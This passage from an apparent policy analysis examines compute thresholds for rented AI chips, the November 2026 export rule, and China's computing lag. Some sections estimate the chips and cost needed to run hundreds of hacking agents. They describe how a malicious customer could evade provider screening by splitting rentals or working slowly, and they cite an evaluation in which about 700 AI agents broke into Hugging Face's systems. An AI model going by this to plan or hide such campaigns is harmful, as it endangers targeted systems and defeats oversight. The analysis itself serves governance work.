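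A more recent study, *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), reports larger gains on a defensive task. The researchers planted 1,034 security flaws in real software and recorded AI models repairing them. They then fine-tuned three sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on the other models' successful repairs, using one H200 for each run. Success at repairing flaws rose by 3.3 to 14.7 percentage points. The largest model went from 58.0 to 72.7 percent, nearly matching GPT-5.4-mini, the closed model whose repairs it had learned from.

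The training data were harder to get than the chips. Lbath and colleagues made more than 16,000 attempts to plant flaws, and only about 6 percent passed their checks. In one experiment with too few examples, fine-tuning made the model worse. Although repairing a flaw differs from exploiting one, both require understanding it, so an attacker with good data might get gains of a similar size.

In all these studies, the fine-tuned model's abilities depended heavily on the released model it was built from. Training that original model takes a run so large that a provider could hardly miss it. Reflection AI used 10,500 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips for four weeks, or about 7 million chip-hours, for the main reinforcement learning stage of Beam's training alone. That cluster was more than 30 times the November 2026 threshold. An attacker who downloads the finished model doesn't have to repeat that run.

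### Why screening by behaviour fails

Suppose a provider tries to identify malicious customers by how they use their chips. It has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are malicious, and its test catches 90 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious customers | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 innocent customers | 9,999 | 989,901 |

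Only about one alarm in 112 is correct. At an hour each, checking them all would take an investigator about five years of full-time work, and the provider would have treated nearly 10,000 innocent customers as suspects. For half of the alarms to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent customer in 11,000.

A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two independent tests of this quality would both flag 81 malicious customers and about 100 innocent ones, few enough for a provider to check. But tests that rely on the same measurements tend to make the same mistakes. If one test flagged a vaccine researcher, the other probably would too.

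Even the single test in this example is much better than any test a provider has. Methods such as Rahman and Tajdari's distinguish training from other work, but not harmful training from harmless training. Providers would need access to the customer's data to do that.

Hosted models can refuse dangerous requests. In the hacking tests in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), refusals sometimes affected the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable more than ability did. An attacker whose requests are refused has a good reason to rent a server and run an open-weight model instead.

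### When misuse needs many chips

Some misuse may take far more inference than a few thousand questions. The most plausible example is a long hacking campaign by a large team of AI agents, which could search many programs for flaws at once and keep trying until something worked. This approach suits hacking because an agent can tell immediately whether an attack has succeeded. There is no such quick check in biology, and when Wallace and colleagues had many copies of gpt-oss vote on the answers to biology questions, the extra computation didn't help.

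There is some evidence that more inference helps with hacking. *Beyond Success Rate* found that it improved results on capture-the-flag challenges for some models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash. It did not find the same for the defensive task of investigating intrusions, where success depended more on careful use of tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. They thought a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code might be able to make that many attempts, but that the number would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

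In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part. Cloud providers' customer screening wasn't relevant because the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, but the incident shows that hundreds of agents can attack the same target.

Using many agents doesn't necessarily require many chips. In the web-hacking tests in *CTFExplorer* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro used 181 agent instances at an average cost of about $2. If each of Wallace and colleagues' 367 attempts cost that much, they would total about $740.

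A rough calculation gives the size of a campaign like the one against Hugging Face. Suppose 700 agents run on Kimi K3 without a break, each processing 50 tokens per second, and the chips achieve 10 percent of their peak speed, since inference often leaves them waiting for data from memory:

700 × 50 × 2 × 104 billion ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.1) ≈ 74 H100s

Because each copy of the model needs 32 chips, the attacker would rent 96, which would cost about $140,000 a month at $2 per chip-hour. The provider would notice a customer of that size but would have little reason for suspicion, since a start-up with a popular chatbot might rent as many. The cluster would be an eighth of the November 2026 threshold, which on these assumptions corresponds to about 7,000 agents. But if the chips ran at 1 percent of peak speed, 700 agents would need about 740 H100s, which would nearly reach the threshold.

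Screening is much more likely to work against a campaign of several thousand agents. If only 1,000 customers rented enough chips to run such a campaign, a test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would produce ten false alarms. If the attacker worked for a company based in China or another listed country, the November 2026 rule could also require a licence.

The attacker could still avoid attention by renting from several providers or working more slowly. In principle, 70 agents running for 100 days do as much work as 7,000 running for one day, and by the same calculation the 70 would fit on a single 32-chip copy of Kimi K3. A campaign would have to be both large and urgent to stand out, such as an attempt to exploit a newly discovered flaw in thousands of systems before their owners could fix it.

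## Can one compute threshold serve both goals over time?

No single threshold can serve both goals for long. Developers need less computation each year to build a model with a given ability, so a threshold meant to keep that ability out of reach has to fall. But the leading developers use more computation each year, so a threshold meant to identify them can rise.

### Two effects of cheaper training

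*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, explains both movements in terms of how good a model a developer can train for a given sum of money. That model gets better over time because chipmakers offer more operations per dollar and researchers find ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. The cost of training a program to label photographs with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

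Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a given ability gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the developers with the largest budgets keep reaching new abilities first.

The leaders lose this advantage if performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly mattered. Whether a lead helps with protection also depends on the danger. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading models could find flaws in software before weaker models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

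### The two curves

Two formulas describe these trends in computation:

R(t) = R0 / a^t

F(t) = F0 × g^t

R(t) is the computation needed t years from now to train a model with a particular ability. R0 is its value today, and better methods reduce it by a factor of a each year. F(t) is the size of the largest training runs t years from now. F0 is their size today, and they grow by a factor of g each year.

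A fixed-capability threshold has to stay below R(t), the compute needed to train the dangerous model at time t. Otherwise, someone could train that model without reaching the threshold. As R(t) falls, the threshold has to fall too.

The frontier-relative limit follows F(t). Suppose the aim is to keep a rival L years behind. The best model of L years ago took F(t) / g^L operations to train, and today's methods could reproduce it with a^L times fewer. A rival with equally good methods must therefore be unable to complete a run larger than:

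F(t) / (g × a)^L

If a is 3, g is 5 and the desired lead is one year, the limit is a fifteenth of the largest current run. For a run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10^26 FLOP), the limit is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A customer at the November 2026 threshold would need three and a half years to do that much computation. If the customer had no other chips, BIS could raise the threshold considerably and still preserve a one-year lead. The limit also rises fivefold each year, because the leaders' runs grow at that rate.

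### How fast the curves move

The estimate that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year is fairly well established. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 for the yearly growth factor, g. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that if this growth continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today.

Growth in training compute may slow. Part of the increase has come from longer runs, but Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and developers would reach that limit around 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Frontier runs can't grow twice as fast indefinitely without using an ever larger share of the world's chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models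 gone?* points out that GPT-5 already broke OpenAI's pattern of making each new model about 100 times larger than the last.

Estimates of *a* vary much more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several, with central values from 3 to 20 and error bars from about 1.1 to 300. Developers often keep their training computation secret, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. The author's best guess for *a* is 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

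Some of the disagreement is about whose progress to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models within Meta's Llama families and found yearly gains of four- to fivefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation. Its much higher figure is arguably more relevant to a latecomer who can copy the most efficient developer.

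*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the largest dataset, covering 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Between early 2023 and late 2024, methods shared across the industry cut the computation needed for a given score on a test of academic knowledge by a factor of 7.5, or roughly threefold a year. Among major developers, the smallest training run that reached one modest score shrank 50-fold in about two years, or sevenfold a year. A value of 3 for *a* is therefore cautious.

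### An example

If training a model to have a certain ability takes 10^25 FLOP today, a cluster at the November 2026 threshold would need about 13 months to do it. The table shows how long a customer would need to reach the same ability on that cluster if the customer started training later.

| Start of the run | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 13 months | 13 months | 13 months |
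| In one year | 6 months | 4 months | 5 to 6 weeks |
| In two years | 14 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 days |
| In four years | 3 to 4 weeks | 5 days | 1 hour |

Few groups would pay for hundreds of chips for 13 months and risk discovery throughout, so needing a run that long is an obstacle, but a five-day run is an ordinary rental. Even with a = 2, the obstacle is largely gone after four years.

The cost of the run falls faster than the time it takes. At $2 per H100-hour, the run would cost about $14 million today. If *a* is 3, better methods alone would reduce that to about $170,000 in four years. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips also deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year. If rental prices fell to match, the run would cost about $35,000.

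BIS could respond by changing the threshold. The next table shows the threshold, in H100s, that would keep this run at 13 months, and what the threshold would be if it grew at the same rate as frontier runs.

| Date | Keeps the example run at 13 months (a = 3) | Grows with frontier runs (g = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 758 | 758 |
| In two years | 84 | about 19,000 |
| In four years | 9 | about 474,000 |

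The frontier column is probably somewhat too high, since part of the growth comes from longer runs, which don't require more chips. But the two columns would still differ by a factor of thousands. A threshold of nine H100s would cover anyone who rented a second eight-chip server, including university groups and small start-ups, while a threshold of 474,000 would exempt almost every customer.

Running a finished model also takes less compute over time. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combined four estimates, giving the most weight to an estimate of inference efficiency, and put the efficiency gain at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. At the central rate, a hacking campaign that needs 96 H100s today would need the equivalent of about 15 in two years.

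Tadepalli mainly examines whether AI systems that do AI research could accelerate progress without additional chips. The conditions for this held in 49 percent of simulations, though Tadepalli cautions against reading that as a probability. If progress did accelerate, *a* would increase, and any schedule for lowering a threshold would soon be out of date.

### The shortcut of open weights

The calculation so far assumes that everyone who wants an ability has to train a model, but someone who downloads an open-weight model skips that step. Pilz and colleagues say that publishing a model's parameters spreads its abilities immediately and irreversibly.

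Suppose a group can afford a thousandth of the computation that a leading developer used. If a is 3, the group would have to wait more than six years to train an equally capable model. If a is 10, it would have to wait three years. If another developer publishes an equally capable model, the group has to wait only as long as the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

Recent measurements put that lag at well under a year. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January. The estimated lag in hacking is somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data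 Insights* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

The measured lag of open-weight models also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Public benchmarks may therefore understate the lag. Even ten months is much shorter than the years a small group would have to wait before it could afford the training.

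A model less capable than the leading ones can still be dangerous. According to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

Open weights also shorten the lead that a frontier-relative policy can preserve, because a rival can use the published models. But those models don't let the rival overtake the developers who published them, and the leaders can keep their newest models closed. For a fixed-capability goal, a training compute threshold becomes irrelevant once one model with the dangerous ability is published.

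### Do small developers share the gains?

Training efficiency may improve more slowly for people with few chips than the usual estimates imply. An earlier study concluded that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing modern improvements from small models and measuring how much more computation the models then needed. Even after adding improvements reported in other research, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, or about 1.5-fold a year.

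Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's chatbots are built. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that these two changes account for 88 percent of the gains they could explain at the scale of 2023, measured logarithmically.

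If a were only 1.5, the example run would still take about 11 weeks in four years' time. The threshold would become less effective more slowly, so BIS would have longer to adjust it.

But the experiments are a weak guide to a run of 10^25 FLOP. As Epoch AI notes, they used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from there to 10^23. The example run is 100 times larger still, so the larger gains might apply to it. The experiments also didn't test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the large model's abilities with 3 percent of the training computation.

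The results of Mertens and colleagues also suggest that small runs have benefited. They found a 50-fold reduction in the necessary computation, from about 10^23 FLOP to less than 3 × 10^21, far below the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest for someone who trains a model from scratch on a few servers without help from a larger model. Few attackers would do that while they could download a model instead.

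### Is computation still a good measure?

A second objection is that training computation predicts ability less well than it used to. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around ever-larger initial training runs would become less suitable as developers turned to reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustration in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with 10^26 by making many attempts at each problem or reasoning for longer. If *a* is 3, this hundredfold reduction in training computation equals about four years of progress.

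*Beyond Training* also compares existing laws that set training thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. The November 2026 rule largely avoids this weakness because it covers both training and inference. But a user who needs an answer only occasionally can have a model reason for a long time on a small cluster and stay far below the threshold.

Mertens and colleagues found that, after accounting for developer and release date, models near the top of the range used computation 41 times more efficiently than those near the bottom. A regulator who knew only how much computation a training run used could therefore badly misjudge the model's capabilities.

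Computation is a more reliable guide to the best performance anyone could achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that larger base models often scored worse than smaller ones, but that the best results after further training rose steadily with computation. Mertens and colleagues likewise attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to computation. Over the period they studied, the computation used to train the best model grew almost 5,000-fold, far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods. These findings support using large thresholds to find leading developers. They give little reason to expect a threshold to keep catching models with a fixed ability, because the best result achievable with a given amount of computation improves every year.

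### Fixed and relative thresholds in law

Lawmakers have tried several ways to keep a threshold current. Most of the examples below come from *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. The idea of a frontier-connected threshold comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

| Law or proposal | Threshold | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Commerce Department updates it |
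| California's SB 1047, May 2024 version | 10^26 FLOP, or performance equal to that of a 10^26 FLOP model in 2024 | Ability stays fixed, so the computation covered falls |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | 10^26 FLOP and a cost above $100 million | An agency could change the FLOP figure from 2027, but not the cost |
| EU AI Act | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Definition follows the frontier; the Commission can amend the FLOP figure |
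| Frontier-connected threshold | Within a factor of 10, for example, of the largest model so far | Rises automatically |
| November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | Stays fixed until BIS revises it |

The May 2024 version of SB 1047 comes closest to a fixed-capability threshold. The final version would instead have stopped covering runs once cheaper computing brought their cost below $100 million. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If prices fell as fast as Epoch AI estimates chip performance per dollar is rising, the same run would cost less than $100 million within a year.

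A frontier-connected threshold has the opposite bias. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a model that matches today's record will be more than a factor of 10 below the new record after about 17 months. A developer who repeated the same run in 2029 would escape scrutiny, even though the model would be just as dangerous. The threshold is reasonable if regulators want early warning of abilities nobody has seen yet.

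A fixed compute threshold serves both goals less well over time. It misses more and more models with a given dangerous ability, and it covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier. Epoch AI expects the number of models above 10^26 FLOP to grow from about 30 at the start of 2027 to more than 200 by the start of 2030.

The executive order set a lower threshold for biology, 10^23 FLOP, because specialised models need less computation. A customer at the November 2026 threshold could still reach that figure in about four days. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP according to Pilz and colleagues, a thousandth of the order's figure.

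### Revising the threshold or testing the model

Regulators can update a threshold, but their record is poor. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts, the measure then became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years. BIS can now act quickly, as it did when it issued the November 2026 rule without a draft for comment. That speed would help it raise the threshold for a frontier-relative goal, but it would not make a nine-chip threshold less burdensome.

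Testing what a model can do would avoid having to guess its abilities from the amount of computation used to train it. But most such tests have to wait until the developer has trained the model, and a cloud provider has to decide before training whether to supply the chips. The provider would also depend on the customer to submit the model, which a large developer with a reputation to protect might do but a group planning an attack would not.

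*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute thresholds as a way to identify models that need a closer look, and capability thresholds, which rely on tests, as a better basis for decisions about those models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses whether to set the compute threshold above, at or below the current frontier. A threshold at the frontier leaves regulators with a few dozen models to test. To find every model with a given dangerous ability, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring in developers who are harder to identify and less likely to cooperate.

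## Does cutting off rented chips keep a rival behind the frontier?

Cutting off rented chips would probably put Chinese developers a few months further behind the American leaders, as long as China did not find other chips to use instead. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Rented chips supply a large share of the computing power that Chinese developers can use.
2. China cannot replace those chips soon.
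3. Developers with less computing power lag further behind.

Current estimates put the rented share at around a third. How soon China could replace those chips depends as much on decisions in Washington and Beijing as on Chinese factories. Even a large loss of chips adds fairly few months to China's lag behind the frontier.

### How much computing power does China rent?

In the first half of 2026, ChinaTalk added up China's AI chips by source, in H100-equivalents:

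| Source | Central estimate | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 0.90 million | 0.56 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought lawfully from foreign companies | 0.46 million | 0.40 to 0.57 million | 16% |
| Smuggled | 0.45 million | 0.19 to 1.35 million | 16% |
| All sources | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

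The figure for rented chips is the least reliable, since it relies on press reports, tender documents and a multiplier for unreported deals. But *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, also puts the share at roughly 30 percent.

The rented share would be smaller if smugglers had brought in more chips than ChinaTalk's estimate. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted NVIDIA chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 8.4 kilowatts at its peak, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.4 million H100s. That conversion is rough, because newer chips do more work per watt and cooling uses some of a site's power. With 1.4 million smuggled chips, China's total would rise to about 3.8 million and the rented share would fall to 27 percent.

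Nanos and colleagues base part of their case on trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server and China records where the server was made, so the difference shows how much passes through other countries. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. But the customs category also includes ordinary servers, so the total is not a precise measure of smuggling.

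A separate ChinaTalk analysis started from the work China's chips do, such as answering chatbot users, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The match adds only limited support, because the result depends on a guess that 20 percent of the chips are working at any moment. At 10 percent, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

Rented chips may matter more for training than for other work. The same analysis estimates that Chinese organisations spend about 300 million H100-hours a year on training, compared with the 350 million needed for a single run the size of Grok 4's. It converts this to a dedicated pool of only 128,000 H100-equivalents, which must be the best chips available. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster of 36,000 Blackwells would have equalled about 90,000 H100s.

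ChinaTalk's chip count doubts that Chinese firms can use rented chips for large training runs, because of communication delays. That objection makes sense for a run spread over distant sites, but not for one in a single big data centre. The chips in a run mostly exchange data with one another, so their distance from an engineer in Beijing hardly matters. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their latest models in Southeast Asia. A commenter on the article thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle than delays.

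### What could replace the rented chips?

Huawei made more than three-quarters of the domestic computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate. Manufacturing capacity limits its output. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is working at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

Testimony by David Feith, published by the Hudson Institute, cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of NVIDIA's B300 chips in 2026, or about 1 to 2 percent of American production. If one B300 counts as two and a half H100s, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. At this rate, Huawei would need two and a half to six and a half years to replace a million rented H100s, even if all its chips went to that purpose.

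Huawei's output should grow, and other Chinese companies make AI chips too. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, reports that Alibaba's chief executive called its new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. But Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they project that it will remain far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, so it mainly lacks good chips.

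China could get more chips much faster by importing them. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so that shipment alone would replace more than half of the rented chips in ChinaTalk's estimate. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) calculates that the American limit on H200 sales could allow up to 2 million.

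For now, neither side is letting China replace rented chips with imported ones. NVIDIA has stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licences, and Beijing has urged Chinese firms to use domestic chips. Either government could change its policy much sooner than SMIC could build a factory. If both did, the United States would be selling China enough chips to replace the rented ones it had cut off.

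Smuggling is another possible substitute for renting. Epoch AI notes that restrictions on NVIDIA's H20, a weaker chip made for China, gave Chinese buyers more reason to smuggle in 2025, and a ban on renting could do the same. Epoch AI has also doubted that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with large American cloud companies. Smuggled chips are also harder to use in large clusters because NVIDIA won't service them.

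Chinese companies could also replace chips rented in Malaysia with chips in American data centres, which the November rule apparently leaves open to them.

### What happened in the first weeks

Chinese companies anticipated the restrictions and tried to reserve capacity abroad a few days before BIS announced the rule, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). Demand was already growing quickly. Kok and colleagues cite a pre-rule forecast by the Institute for Progress that Chinese firms' rented capacity would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. The rule may therefore do more to prevent growth than to take away chips that Chinese firms already use.

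A week after the rule took effect, the *Financial Times* reported that NVIDIA had told server makers including Dell and Supermicro to halt shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026) says nobody yet knew whether the halt was temporary. The halt affects customers in those countries whether or not they serve Chinese companies. One cloud executive complained of having no guidance on how to apply for a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

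Kok and colleagues report that bankers also reacted quickly, pausing work on a proposed $480 million loan for NVIDIA chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

So far there is more evidence that deals have been delayed than that they have been cancelled. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that the British cloud company Nscale has agreements with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese firms, including a plan for Tencent to lease about 6,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips in Indonesia. Nscale now faces a review under the new rule, and the deals are at different stages.

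Tencent's president said on an earnings call that reduced access could make a future model take longer to develop and that it "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. These statements are weak evidence of the size of the effect, because executives have reasons to prepare investors for bad news. Spending decisions are better evidence, and Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026) relays a Reuters report from 2 December that all three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for NVIDIA chips and computing services to domestic alternatives.

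An analyst at Maybank, a Malaysian bank, expects the large companies to cope best because they invested early in their own data centres and hardware. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, would have to rent from their rivals. If this forecast is right, the rule could hurt some of China's strongest model developers more than the country's total loss of chips suggests.

Chinese developers might also respond by training models at home and having them run abroad. It is too early to check this prediction against data, but it is plausible because the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered. A Malaysian company that downloads Kimi K3 and sells access to it is not a Chinese customer, however many chips it uses. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services already give Chinese models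 a way to spread.

A host that ran the model on Moonshot's behalf might still need a licence, since the rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. But a developer with an open-weight model can reach foreign users without such an arrangement. It could then use more of its domestic chips for training, which would reduce the rule's effect on the next generation of models.

### How much longer would the lag be?

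The formula for the frontier-relative limit can be turned around to estimate a lag. Suppose the leaders can complete training runs k times as large as a rival's, and both sides have equally good methods. The rival's lag in years is:

L = ln k / ln(g × a)

As before, g is the yearly growth of frontier training runs and a is the yearly improvement in training methods. If g is 5 and a is 3, a rival with one-sixth of the leader's computing power is about eight months behind. Recent comparisons of open-weight and closed models found a similar lag of four to ten months, although they measure something slightly different.

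With the same values, halving a rival's computing power adds only about three months to its lag. The leaders are advancing so fast that a rival with half the chips can soon train what it could have trained with all of them.

Losing every rented chip in ChinaTalk's estimate would reduce China's computing power by 36 percent and add about two months to its lag behind the frontier. If rentals grew as the Institute for Progress forecast, losing the 2.8 million H100-equivalents rented by the end of 2027 would add about four months, even if China's other sources of computing power had not grown in the meantime.

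These results depend on the pace of progress. If methods improved tenfold a year, halving a rival's computing power would add two months to its lag. If frontier training runs grew only 2.5-fold a year and methods improved threefold, the same cut would add four months. The extra lag would last as long as the rival's relative shortage did, and would shrink if China found replacements.

The formula probably understates the effect on developers who train mainly on rented chips. A company that loses two-thirds of its best training chips falls back by nearly five months, whatever happens to the national total. It also needs chips for experiments that lead to better methods. But it can move chips from serving users to training, and learn from a competitor's model instead of discovering everything itself.

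*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists distilling American models, along with smuggled and rented chips, as one of three things that kept Chinese developers close to the frontier. In the article's illustration, the American lead grows from between three and six months to nine months as Washington and American companies restrict all three. This is a commentator's forecast, and cloud rules would account for only part of the change.

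Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares two scenarios for American policy. In the looser one, Chinese firms can rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the stricter one, the United States restricts remote access, acts against smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap in the table is the computing power installed in the United States divided by the total available to Chinese firms. The last column applies the formula above, assuming that the largest training runs differ by the same ratio.

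| Scenario | Year | Gap in computing power | Lag implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2027 | 7 to 1 | 9 months |
| Looser, Chinese chip production expands slowly | 2030 | 5 to 1 | 7 months |
| Looser, it expands quickly | 2030 | 3 to 1 | 5 months |
| Stricter | 2027 | 12 to 1, up from 6 to 1 without the controls | 11 months, up from 8 |
| Stricter, Chinese chip production expands slowly | 2030 | 17 to 1 | 13 months |
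| Stricter, it expands quickly | 2030 | 5 to 1 | 7 months |

By 2030, the stricter policy would add between two and five and a half months to China's lag, with the largest increase if Chinese chip production is weak. If production is strong, the strict policy would leave China in the same position as a loose policy with weak production. Rhodium Group considers a muddled policy between the two more likely than either, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

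The formula could fail altogether if AI systems took over AI research. Better methods would come from running many AI systems as researchers, which takes chips, so a country with fewer chips would also improve its methods more slowly. Its lag could keep growing instead of settling at a fixed number of months. Rhodium Group describes this as the central dispute. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect a short period in which a lead in computing power could become decisive. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, expects a more ordinary course of development and thinks that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips.

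### Renting instead of selling

Some people who accept that China will get American computing power would rather rent it out than sell the chips, because the provider can meter a rental and end it, and the customer keeps no hardware. The Institute for Progress, which was not writing about China, argues for exporting cloud services to countries that are not close allies, partly because these services are faster to deploy and more secure than hardware alone.

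Cutting off a customer's rented chips does not take away a model it has already trained and copied out of the data centre. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The customer could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about three and a half hours. A customer that loses access halfway through a training run can continue from the last saved copy if it can find chips elsewhere.

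A provider could keep the model on its own machines and let the customer use it only through a hosted service. That would require more control than an IaaS provider has, and few developers would hand over their most valuable property on those terms.

If the goal is to keep China behind the frontier, though, keeping a model is less useful to China than keeping the chips. The model becomes outdated as the leaders advance, while the chips can train its successor. Renting therefore does less to close the gap than selling the same number of chips, if the government is willing to end the rentals. If the government instead wants to keep China from ever reaching a particular ability, one finished training run can be enough to defeat that goal.

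Access is also hard to withdraw in practice. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. Operators and banks plan around those contracts, so they lose money when the government cuts the customer off. A threat to withdraw access also works best on customers with no alternative. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving money to domestic chips within about two weeks of the November rule, and they would probably be slower to depend on American computing power again if BIS relaxed the rule.

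With licences, BIS could allow rentals for running finished models but refuse them for training, or it could limit the number of chips and the length of the contract. A limit on the number of chips would be much easier to enforce than a limit on how they are used.

### A fixed advantage over China

AI Frontiers proposes managing American chip exports by the ratio of total American to Chinese computing power. It puts the current ratio at roughly 10 to 1 and suggests a target of 8 or 9 to 1, which would leave room for substantial chip sales. Exported chips would also be no better than the best that China mass-produces. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to approve exports only while the ratio is at least 10 to 1.

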